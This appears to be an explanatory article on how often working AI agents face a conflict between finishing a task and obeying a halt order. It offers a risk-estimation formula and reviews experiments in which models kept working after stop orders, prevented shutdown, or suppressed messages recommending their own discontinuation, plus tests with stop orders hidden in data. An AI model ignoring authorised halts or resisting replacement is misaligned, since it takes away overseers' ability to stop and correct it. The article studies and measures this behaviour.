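# How often AI agents at work must choose between finishing a task and being halted

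## What a conflict between finishing and being halted consists of

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as running code, placing orders or sending messages. Agents sometimes receive an order to stop before they have finished. In laboratory tests, researchers deliberately create this situation by ordering an agent to stop mid-task or announcing its replacement, then record whether it complies. Apparently nobody has counted how often the situation comes up in ordinary work.

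For example, an agent might be buying 200,000 shares for a pension fund in small lots over the day. It has bought 120,000 when the price jumps and the exchange pauses trading in the share.

Another agent runs a large battery on the electricity grid. It is scheduled to charge at midday, when power is cheap, and sell through the evening peak. At half past six, with the battery still half full, the grid operator tells it to stop discharging.

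A third agent works for a news site. It has written up a company's results and queued the story for seven o'clock. At ten to seven, an editor puts the story on hold.

All three are invented, but the first is close to something already on sale. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes a feature that lets the US broker's customers link an agent to a separate investment account, where it can trade shares on its own. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the broker was making trading agents available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

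### Models, harnesses and turns

A language model by itself only writes text. It can write a tool call, which is a single request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or submit an order for 500 shares. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that the model needs other software to carry out the request. That software, called the harness, passes the model its messages, runs its tool calls and can end its run. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent uses the word the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

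*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and the record of the conversation. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message with no tool call and control returns to the person. A turn runs from the person's message until the agent stops or someone interrupts it.

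A batch job is a program that runs from start to finish unattended, often on a schedule. An agent can run as a batch job. For example, Claude Code has a non-interactive mode that takes a single prompt, does the work and exits. Because nobody is attending the job, a halt has to come from the system that runs it or from the people who manage that system.

There are two ways to try to halt an agent. Someone can add an order to stop to the messages the model reads, and whether the agent stops then depends on what the model writes next. Or the harness can stop querying the model, so the model writes nothing more.

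### Five conditions

A halt, as the word is used here, is an authorised order or event that stops an agent's task, or the agent itself, before the task is complete. It produces a task-versus-halt conflict only if all of these hold:

1. The agent has work left to do.
2. An authorised halt arrives, meaning one from a person or a rule entitled to stop the work.
3. The agent learns of the halt in time to act on it.
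4. Obeying costs the task.
5. The agent has some way to carry on.

Authority is on the list because an agent is sometimes wrong to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserts orders to stop into recorded agent sessions, gives agents a signature check so that they can tell their operator's order from text planted by an outsider. An agent that keeps working despite a planted order has done the right thing, and a count of conflicts should exclude the episode.

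An agent must register an order to stop before it can weigh that order against its task. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), a server attached an order to stop to the output of a command that the agent had just run. Two OpenAI models acknowledged the order in none of 20 runs, but acknowledged the same words in all 20 when they arrived as an ordinary message. Acknowledgement is only a proxy for registering the order, since the model received the text either way. Still, a count of delivered halts will include some that the agent never registered.

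The fourth condition excludes many everyday interruptions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason people stopped Claude Code early was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32% of interruptions. Those people still wanted the task finished.

The last condition depends more on the harness than on the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines a harness as having at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists "when execution may stop" among the things a harness decides. Munirathinam built such a control, a filter that ends the loop as soon as an order to stop appears. It worked in all 120 runs, as its design guaranteed, because the model was never queried again. Perez makes the same point about law, arguing that a model's output that defies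 a halt has no effect until a program executes it, and that conventional measures such as revoking a credential will stop the program whatever the model writes. The same order can therefore produce a conflict at one firm but not at another that uses the same model.

### The three cases against the conditions

Small changes in the details decide whether each case counts.

| Event | Work left | Authorised | Agent learns in time | Obeying costs the task | Way to carry on |
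|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange pauses the share at 11:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exchange pauses it at 3:52 p.m.; order valid today only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Fund's risk desk messages the agent: no more buying today | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid operator changes the instruction; agent's task is to follow instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same change; agent's task is to sell the stored power tonight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it controls the battery |
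| Editor holds the story; agent ended its turn an hour ago | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Editor messages an agent that is still running, can publish and must do so by seven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exchange pause is the weakest candidate for a conflict, even though it looks like the cleanest halt, because a buyer with hours left to trade loses very little. Cboe, which operates several US stock exchanges, explains that each share has a price band around its average price over the past five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies. If the best bid stays at the top of the band for 15 seconds, or the best offer at the bottom, trading pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction. If the auction cannot reopen trading in the share, the exchange extends it five minutes at a time.

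Even a determined agent could do little about a trading pause. Other exchanges must also wait, and Cboe cancels open options orders on the paused share and accepts no new ones until trading resumes, so the agent can't trade options there instead. Sending more orders would not defy the pause either. According to TSX's *Order Types and Functionality Guide*, the Toronto exchange lets traders enter, change and cancel orders during most halts but does not match them; in the rarer full halt, traders can only cancel. An agent could buy a similar company's shares instead, but that would break the fund's instructions, not the exchange's. Counts of trading pauses will therefore overstate conflicts, probably by a wide margin.

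The risk desk's message creates a conflict because the agent is still connected to the market. If the desk cuts the connection instead, there is no conflict. Robinhood's customers can disconnect their agent at any time, although the broker warns that agent trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A fast agent may finish before the customer disconnects it, and the case then does not meet the first condition.

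In the battery example, whether being halted conflicts with finishing depends on how the task was worded. An agent whose job is to follow the operator's instructions succeeds by obeying the new one, while an agent whose job is to sell the stored power tonight fails by obeying it. The operator's records would show the same event either way. If the operator's signal goes straight to the battery's own controller, the second agent has no way to carry on.

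When a newsroom case fails the test for a conflict, it is usually because no agent is running. Once the agent has queued the story and ended its turn, an ordinary scheduler holds the file, and the editor's hold stops the scheduler. A conflict requires an agent that is still working, has permission to publish, and receives the hold as a message rather than being locked out of publishing.

### What stops, and whether the task survives

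Halts also differ in what they stop. Halting a task leaves the agent running. If a fund cancels a share order, for example, the agent moves on to other work. Halting an agent ends its process. Retiring a model withdraws it for every agent that runs on it. People may learn of a retirement from a decommissioning notice, an announcement that a model or agent will be retired, replaced or withdrawn.

The messages that Biyani and colleagues wrote to resemble real interruptions cover the first two. One tells the agent that the requesting team has cancelled the task and will not merge its changes. Another orders it to "terminate this instance immediately". Others cite a production emergency that needs the computing resources, or a budget that is 95% spent. The cancellation message drew the least non-compliance in all three test settings. The wordings differ in too many ways to say why, but the fourth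 condition would predict this result, since little is lost by stopping work that the team will not use.

Halting an agent does not always end its task. Perez observes that tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent remain after a system is halted. If someone kills the news agent at ten to seven, the queued story still goes out at seven. A task can also be resumed after its process dies. Claude Code by default saves even a non-interactive run as a session that the user can resume, so the interruption may delay the task by only a few minutes.

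Retiring a model seldom meets all five conditions. Operators who have notice can let current tasks finish or switch the harness to another model, and when there is no notice, the model receives no order to stop. On June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models from everyone, and it restored access in stages up to July 1. An agent in the middle of a task on either model would presumably have stopped because its harness got no reply. An agent that reads about its own replacement while it works is an exception. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a test of this case in which an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the assistant.

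Whether obeying costs the task comes down to whether the halt defers the task or loses it. A deferred task can still serve its purpose once the halt lifts; a lost one cannot. Where there is a deadline this is arithmetic. Let D be the time left until the deadline, R the working time that the task still needs, and H the length of the halt. The task survives if

H + R ≤ D,

which is to say, if the halt is no longer than the slack, D − R. At 11:00 the share order has five hours until the close. If it needs two more hours of trading, the slack is three hours, and a five-minute pause uses up less than 3% of it.

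A halt late in the day may leave the agent no time to finish. According to Robinhood's *Stock trading halts*, if a share is in a halt during the last ten minutes of market hours, its main exchange will not reopen trading until the next trading day. The agent may still be able to finish that day on Cboe's own listing exchange, where a share paused after 3:50 p.m. goes into a single closing auction at 4:00 and the agent can enter an order for its remaining shares. If that order is restricted to regular hours, the exchange cancels any part the auction doesn't fill. The task is then delayed if the fund will accept the shares the next day, but it fails if the fund needed them by the close.

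The agent often cannot do this sum because it does not know H. An editor's hold comes with no end time. The agent responds to how long the halt looks likely to last when it arrives, but records made afterwards show how long it did last. Estimates based on these records will miss holds that looked likely to prevent the agent from finishing the task but ended in time.

### Why frequency matters

Laboratory tests measure the conditional rate, which is the share of conflicts in which the agent does not stop. The exposure rate is the number of conflicts per turn, per task or per agent-year. Harm depends on both rates and on what the agent does by carrying on. An agent that ignores 1% of halts and meets 100,000 conflicts a year will ignore 1,000 halts, while an agent that ignores 50% but meets only 100 conflicts will ignore 50.

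Tests don't show how often agents face a halt at work, because researchers choose the situations the agents meet. Biyani and colleagues put a halt into every one of their 63,000 evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues designed each of their environments to offer an opportunity for behaviour that humans would disapprove of. The first versions typically produced no such behaviour, so they changed the environments until some appeared. They warn that this tuning can undermine any analysis of why the behaviour occurs, so they tried out their changes on randomly chosen versions of the scenarios and randomly chosen models. They also emphasise relative rates over absolute ones, because seeing how behaviour shifts when one feature of a scenario changes helps to tell rival explanations apart. Perez reviews the wider experimental record and concludes that "no real-world base rates exist".

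Theorists have long argued that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, and that a sufficiently goal-directed agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off. The five conditions apply whether or not that argument is right.

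## How to calculate the expected number of conflicts

The five conditions make it possible to estimate the number of task-versus-halt conflicts from quantities that people already record, such as how often an exchange pauses a share or how many hours a day an agent works. The estimate is a product:

conflicts per year = h × w × k × c × a

- h is the number of authorised halts per year.
- w is the chance that the agent has work in progress when a halt arrives.
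- k is the chance that it learns of the halt in time to act on it.
- c is the chance that stopping costs the task.
- a is the chance that it could carry on.

Each chance applies only to halts that meet the earlier conditions. So c is the share of halts that prevent the agent from finishing its task, counting only halts that happen while the agent is working and that it learns about in time.

In an invented example, an agent works 8 hours in every 24 and gets 60 halts a year. A third of them, 20, come while it is working. It learns of half of those in time, which leaves 10. Stopping would keep it from finishing the task in one case in five, which leaves 2, and in half of those it could carry on. That makes one conflict a year. A fleet of 500 such agents has 500 conflicts a year, and if the conditional rate is 1%, the agent doesn't stop in five of them. The 1% is also invented, though it is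 close to the overall rates of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% that Biyani and colleagues measured in their three test settings.

Safety engineers have used this method for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke a complex failure into smaller observable events, gave each a probability and combined them. The method assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and the same report calls it a poor fit for language models unless analysts adapt it. This objection has less force here because most of the factors describe work schedules, message channels and deadlines. It does apply to *a*, because someone has to list the ways the agent could carry on, and an agent with a command line may find one that nobody listed.

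An operator with good records could estimate the number of conflicts from those records instead of by multiplication. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates how often a model will misbehave in use by testing it on a uniform sample of real traffic. For GPT-5.4, this gave better estimates than deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Outsiders don't have this traffic, and if an agent meets one conflict a year, even the operator would need a very large sample to find many.

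### Factors that depend on one another

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tells assessors to consider how one step in a chain of events changes the likelihood of the next. Suppose a firm delivers half its halts as messages and half by killing the agent's process. The agent learns of every message in time and could always carry on after one, but it can do neither after a kill. If k and a are each measured across all halts, both are 1/2. Multiplying them gives 1/4, which misses half the conflicts. The agent could carry on after every halt it learns of in time, so the correct value of a is 1 and the product is 1/2.

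Definitions can also make factors depend on each other. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) notes that the chance of injury to a person near an accident cannot be set independently of the chance that someone is there, because both depend on where the analyst draws the danger zone. Similarly, an analyst who counts an agent as having "work in progress" while it waits for a reply will get a higher w and probably a lower c, since stopping an agent that is only waiting tends to set the task back less.

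### Halts at random times

If halts arrive at random times, w equals the share of time that the agent is busy. A year has 525,600 minutes, so with 60 halts a year, each minute has a 1 in 8,760 chance of containing one. The agent is busy for 175,200 minutes, a third of the year, so the expected number of halts during busy minutes is 175,200 ÷ 8,760 = 20, which is also a third of the total. The result is the same whether the busy minutes form one long shift or hundreds of short ones.

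Wolff (1982), in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, proved the general result for Poisson arrivals, which occur independently of one another at a given average rate. The expected number of arrivals that occur while a system is in a given state equals the arrival rate times the expected time the system spends in that state. Arrivals may change the system, as a halt does when it stops an agent, but future arrivals must not depend on what the system has done so far. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* examines the rule without assuming Poisson arrivals. Its condition is that the arrival rate at any moment does not depend on the system's state at that moment.

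Halts may be more common at certain hours, and Wolff's paper accounts for this by weighting each hour by its halt rate. Suppose the agent works from nine to five, and halts are three times as frequent during those hours as during the rest of the day. The 8 working hours then have a total weight of 24, and the 16 idle hours have a total weight of 16. So w is 24/40, or 3/5, and 36 of the 60 halts happen while the agent is working.

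A random halt is also more likely to interrupt a long task than a short one, which affects c. If an agent does nine ten-minute tasks and one ninety-minute task in a day, the long task takes up half its busy time, so half the halts interrupt that task. If only the long task has a deadline that a halt would make the agent miss, c is 1/2, even though only one task in ten has such a deadline.

### Halts that people time around the agent's work

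The share-of-time rule fails when whoever sends the halt takes the agent's activity into account. For example, if an operator schedules maintenance updates for the agent's idle hours, w is zero for those halts, however long the agent's working day. In an equivalent example from *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), each customer's service always ends before the next customer arrives, so every arrival finds the queue empty even though the server is busy part of the time.

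A halt that arrives in idle hours can still cause a conflict if it outlasts them. An order to stop buying, sent at six in the morning, may still be in force when the agent starts at nine. A similar problem arises in the chemical industry's layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the yearly frequency of an initial failure by the chances that later safeguards fail. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes an eight-hour chemical reaction that can run out of control if cooling fails during a critical two hours. The cooling may have failed earlier without anyone noticing until the reaction runs out of control, so multiplying the failure rate by the share of the year that those two-hour periods occupy would undercount the accidents.

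The same correction applies to agents. A halt that lasts H hours overlaps the working day if it starts during working hours or up to H hours before them. With an eight-hour working day and four-hour halts that start at random times, that window is 12 hours out of 24, so w is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Human interruptions move w in the opposite direction, because people interrupt an agent when they see it doing something. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the coding agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. If all 60 halts in the example came from people watching the agent work, w would be 1 and the agent would face three conflicts a year.

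Bridges and his coauthors correct for this when they estimate the chance that someone will be near an accident. If an alarm would bring workers to the area, they set that chance at 1, regardless of how much of the day workers normally spend there. Analysts often get these factors wrong. In a review of about 200 scenarios at one large client, they misused the chance that people would be present roughly 90% of the time, and the share of time at risk essentially every time.

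Halts could look random in a list of times and still depend on the agent's work, so checking that they look random isn't enough. *Analysis of Triggered Packet Streams* (2026) studies a similar case in network traffic, where one packet triggers another after a delay. The triggered packets on their own form a Poisson process, but each one means that an earlier packet has already added to the workload, so Wolff's rule does not directly apply.

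The remedy is to estimate each kind of halt separately and add the results. Suppose 20 of the 60 halts are for maintenance in idle hours, 20 are caused by outside events at random times, and 20 are interruptions by people watching the agent. The agent would be busy during none of the maintenance halts, about 7 of the outside events and all 20 of the interruptions. With the other factors unchanged, the total is about 1.3 conflicts a year.

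### Which factor matters most

Doubling any factor doubles the expected number of conflicts, so each factor's effect on the result depends on how far it could be from its assumed value. Bridges and his coauthors say that any factor in their industry's risk calculations could usually be about ten times too high or too low. In the example, dividing any one factor by ten cuts the result to 0.1 conflicts a year. The factors differ in how much they can increase, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

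| Factor raised | Value in the example | Ten times higher, or 1 if that is lower | Conflicts per agent-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts per year (h) | 60 | 600 | 10 |
| Work in progress (w) | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Learns in time (k) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stopping costs the task (c) | 1/5 | 1 | 5 |
| Could carry on (a) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

With these numbers, the count of halts matters most, followed by the chance that stopping makes the task fail. The count of halts also limits the result, since an agent with 60 halts can meet at most 60 conflicts. The chance of task failure is harder to estimate because it depends on each task's slack. Errors in the factors multiply, so if all five are double their true values, the estimate is 32 times the true value.

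An operator who wants fewer conflicts would start elsewhere, with a, since a harness that enforces every halt itself brings a down to zero.

The conditional rate varies widely between models. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, it reached 11.7% for one model in one setting but never exceeded 0.3% for two others. For the fleet's 500 conflicts a year, a rate of 11.7% would mean about 58 failures, and a rate of 0.3% would mean fewer than two.

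### Halts that hit a whole fleet

So far each agent has had its own halts. Now suppose that all 500 agents work the same hours on the same kind of task through the same harness, and that every halt reaches all of them. The fleet gets 60 halts a year, and on average one of them produces a conflict for all 500 agents at once. The average is still 500 conflicts a year, because averages add up whether or not the agents' halts are linked.

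The yearly total varies much more when conflicts are fleet-wide. If fleet-wide conflicts arrive at random, a year has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having at least two, which means 1,000 or more individual conflicts. If each agent is instead halted separately and at random, the yearly total would usually be between about 455 and 545.

Failures to stop also come in clusters. If the agents respond independently, a fleet-wide conflict leaves the staff with about five running agents to deal with at once. If the agents run on one model and respond identically to the same message, one fleet-wide conflict in 100 causes 500 failures and the rest cause none. The 500 failures would happen about once a century, and the average would still be five a year.

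A year without conflicts is therefore weak evidence that such a fleet is safe. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that estimating probabilities purely from observed frequencies may give an event a probability of zero because it hasn't happened yet. They warn that this rewards companies for collecting less data. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it, would keep the probability above zero.

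### Per turn, per task or per agent-year

The rate of conflicts is the number of conflicts divided by the number of opportunities for one. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a self-driving system that drives more miles has more chances to produce a reportable event, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the system is less reliable. For agents, there are several possible denominators, and they can give different results. The figures below are invented.

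| Workflow | Tasks a year | Turns a year | Conflicts per agent-year | Per 1,000 tasks | Per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Battery dispatch | 365 | 8,760 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Publishing | 250 | 250 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each workflow has the highest conflict rate on one measure. Trading has the most conflicts per agent-year because it handles so many orders. The battery agent has the most per task because each task lasts a full day. It also has the fewest per turn because it takes a new turn every hour.

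Airlines have the same problem. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, compared nine ways of stating the risk of flying. Of 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. Most of the danger is in taking off and landing, so flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is about three times as risky as flying nonstop, though the distance is almost the same. A rate per mile does not show this difference. Barnett concludes that the risk should be measured per flight.

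The best unit for the conflict rate depends on what causes the halts. If halts arrive at random through the working day, the expected number of conflicts grows with hours worked, so a rate per hour makes sense. Splitting the same work into more turns would lower the rate per turn without preventing any conflicts. If an editor reviews every story and cancels some, the expected number grows with the number of stories, so a rate per task makes more sense.

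The choice of unit also affects how serious the risk looks. The battery agent meets a conflict in only one turn out of 4,380, but if conflicts arrive at random, it has an 86% chance of meeting at least one in a year. Gasiola and her coauthors warn that companies assessing their own systems could choose whichever definition suits them, and recommend requiring estimates under several. Barnett is wary of giving readers several measures, because the data contradict the assumptions behind some of them. An operator could satisfy both by choosing the unit that fits the source of its halts and publishing its yearly numbers of turns, tasks and working hours, so that anyone can calculate the other rates.

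The term "per agent-year" needs a definition, because a calendar year differs from a year of running time. Idaho National Laboratory converts between the two for a type of large coolant leak in nuclear reactors. It assumes that reactors run 90% of the time, so it divides 6.1 leaks per million calendar years by 0.9 to get about 6.8 per million years of operation. For agents the gap can be much wider. Suppose one agent works 8 hours a day and meets one conflict per calendar year, which is three per year of running time. A second agent that works around the clock and meets two conflicts a year has twice the first agent's rate by calendar time, but a rate one-third lower by running time.

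## What controlled experiments show about agents halted in mid-task

Controlled experiments can measure how often agents respond properly when halted, but not how often halts come up at work, because the researchers decide how many to include. For instance, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,072 test scenarios for agents, 67 for each of 16 kinds of risk. One of these risks is failing to respond properly to an interruption, so interruption scenarios make up one-sixteenth of the collection regardless of how common interruptions are at work.

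Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, and Munirathinam both summarise an influential early finding that some leading models, when warned mid-task of an approaching shutdown, often prevented it and kept working, sometimes despite an instruction to allow it. Later experiments have used more ordinary interruptions. Conditional rates in these experiments range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the wording of the order and how it reaches the agent.

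### Which halts the researchers choose

Biyani and colleagues came closest to testing an everyday interruption. They inserted orders to stop into recorded agent sessions. Seven models each received six different orders at ten points in 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults to repair in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, asked to postpone the halt or issued another command for the task.

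The results give the six orders equal weight, but they would not be equally common in a workplace. In the developer sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain requests to stop but only 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled. Suppose nine in ten halts at a firm are cancellations and the rest are plain requests. The firm's conditional rate would be 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 2.7%, or about 0.5%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 2.5%, almost five times as high, for the same models doing the same work. Applying a laboratory rate to a workplace therefore requires knowing how often each kind of halt occurs there.

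The models often gave unfinished work as their reason for carrying on. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the explanations. Putting the task first or being nearly finished accounted for 26% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 27% on Terminal-Bench and 34% in the developer sessions. Doubts about whether the order was genuine accounted for 8%, 39% and 21% respectively. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench contained no reason. The stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour, but these figures suggest that a conditional rate reflects other factors, such as suspicion of the message, as well as attachment to the task.

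Non-compliance rose toward the end of the task on SWE-bench but not on Terminal-Bench or in the developer sessions, though one might expect a rise in all three if unfinished work were the main cause. On SWE-bench, the rate went from 0.3% in the first tenth of the session to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end, partly because models questioned the order less often when it came late. In the developer sessions, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout.

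The method cannot show what would have happened if an agent had kept going, because the harness blocked the commands that models proposed. It would also count an agent that talked its operator out of issuing the order as fully compliant, because the test starts when the order arrives. All three collections consist of software work, and none of the tasks involves trading, energy dispatch or publishing.

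### Whether the agent can check the order

The low failure rates in this experiment depend heavily on the signature check. Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same six orders as plain text, with no trusted operator and nothing to verify. Models failed to comply in 502 of 4,200 responses on the two benchmark collections, or about 12%, compared with about 2% once the check was available. In 77% of the 502 failures, the model continued the task without objecting.

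The experiments also included Terminal-Bench tasks in which an order to halt was hidden in data that the agents read, such as spreadsheets and query results. The correct response in these cases is to keep working.

| Model | Non-compliance with check | Non-compliance without check | Stopped by hidden order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
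| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

All the figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5 obeyed every signed order but kept working after almost a quarter of the unsigned ones, and it rarely stopped for a hidden order. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who gave the order. When models can't verify who sent an order, those that obey their operator more readily also tend to obey strangers more readily.

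An operator who types "stop" into a chat window usually attaches no signature, so the unsigned rates may be the better guide to workplaces where agents are halted that way. Those rates are less precise because they come from 300 responses per model on each benchmark, and some of the non-compliance may be reasonable caution. Verification doesn't ensure compliance either. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed the signature. In one SWE-bench trial, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted.

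The check also changed which orders models followed most often. They complied most often with the cancellation notice when the check was present, and with an emergency halt from a human overseer when it was absent. Without the check, they complied least often with a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, disregarding it in 21% of trials on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi treated one budget warning's instruction to stop as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

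### Noticing an order and obeying it

Munirathinam's experiment separates two steps that a single conditional rate combines. An agent had to inspect a server and summarise its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After its first or second command, it received an order to halt, either as an ordinary message or in the command's output. The agent still had commands to run and could have run them.

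GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two OpenAI models in the test, stopped in none of 40 runs. After the order to halt, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the inspection. In half of the runs, the order appeared in command output and they did not acknowledge it, which could explain why they continued. In the other half, they acknowledged every order and still finished the job, typically mentioning the halt only in the final summary.

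The result did not hold for every model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with orders in command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged 19 of 20 orders and stopped for 16. GPT-4o-mini again stopped for none. Gemini completed the inspection in all ten control runs, which had no order to stop, so the orders caused it to stop. In a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100.

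With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 80% is 56% to 94%. The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and developers have replaced both several times. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, failed to comply in only 0.3% of the Terminal-Bench trials, where Biyani and colleagues also attached the order to the result of a command. The two experiments differ in task, wording and scoring, and only one offered a signature check, so the gap between 100% and 0.3% does not measure progress. But it does show that an estimate based on a conditional rate from another model or harness could be badly wrong.

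It is debatable whether the OpenAI models did anything wrong. The order in the command output came from the server in an unfamiliar format, and an agent had no way to verify it. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send the same text. The inspection was also read-only, so the extra commands did no damage. The models' behavior is harder to excuse in the runs with an ordinary message, because that is how the agent normally gets its instructions.

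### What goal conflicts and threats of replacement add

Unlike an agent ordered to stop, an agent that reads a decommissioning notice can legitimately keep working, so any misconduct lies in how it responds to the notice. Järviniemi and colleagues included such notices in a much larger experiment on what they call unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. They built 11 settings, mostly in offices, where an AI might sort a chief executive's messages, filter spam or review security alerts. They then varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

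Six of the factors would matter to a system that pursues a goal and weighs consequences. They include whether the agent has a stated goal, whether the company's plans conflict with that goal, whether the agent faces replacement, and whether misconduct would actually achieve anything. The other six, such as the calendar date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about acting independently, have no such strategic meaning. Because the researchers drew each factor at random, a regression can estimate the effect of one while allowing for the rest:

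p / (1 − p) = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, so the left side is its odds. The term b is a baseline for the given model and setting, and each c is one factor's contribution. A factor that adds 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds, whatever the values of the others.

Conflict between the agent's goal and the company's had one of the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour, and more capable models were more sensitive to it. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in a given setting, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats of replacement also tended to increase it, but less consistently. The strategic factors as a group explained about as much of the behaviour as the non-strategic factors.

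Some of this behaviour has an innocent explanation. The effect of goal conflict was especially large for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in a setting where an employee asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Those models almost never withheld the email unless there was a goal conflict. When they withheld it, they often asked the employee for clarification. They still failed to carry out the request, but a person in the same job might have done the same.

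The published counts also bear on self-preservation. In three versions of the message-sorting setting, models suppressed a colleague's recommendation to discontinue the assistant in 5.6% of runs, to cancel its planned improvements in 5.1%, and to cancel its wider rollout in 5.0%. The researchers sampled some models more than others, so small differences mean little, but the threat of being discontinued evidently had little more effect than the threat of losing an upgrade. Across the whole experiment, whether the misconduct would succeed made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive it.

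Even with more than 600,000 runs, the experiment cannot show how often agents at work receive decommissioning notices, because the researchers set the rates themselves. Where the setting let them vary these factors, they gave the agent a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%. They chose high shares to see more of the behaviour.

### Tuning a test until something happens

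Järviniemi and colleagues usually had to revise their settings before any unsanctioned behaviour appeared. Some settings needed a couple of changes, while others needed about a dozen or a substantial rewrite. The final rate of unsanctioned behaviour across all runs was 21%. That number depends on how long they kept revising, so it is not an estimate of how likely an office assistant is to misbehave. Even after the revisions, GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of the 11 settings.

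Revision of this kind can also distort comparisons through circular analysis, in which researchers use the same behaviour both to select a test and to draw conclusions from it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each one 20 times. The average version produces one case of misbehaviour, but there is about a 79% chance that at least one version produces three or more by luck. The researcher keeps the version with the most cases, deletes the threat and runs it another 20 times. The expected result is now one case, so the threat appears to have tripled the rate even though it had no effect.

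The drop occurs because an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. More runs of the chosen version would show that luck had raised the first result. But if the researcher revises only the version with the threat, the revisions may work only in combination with the threat, and more runs would not fix that.

Järviniemi and colleagues limited both problems by testing their changes on randomly chosen versions and models. But threats and goal conflicts were each present more often than absent during tuning, so the researchers got more feedback about those conditions and may have tuned the settings to suit them. They consider this a minor limitation for comparisons between factors.

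### The dispute over contrived scenarios

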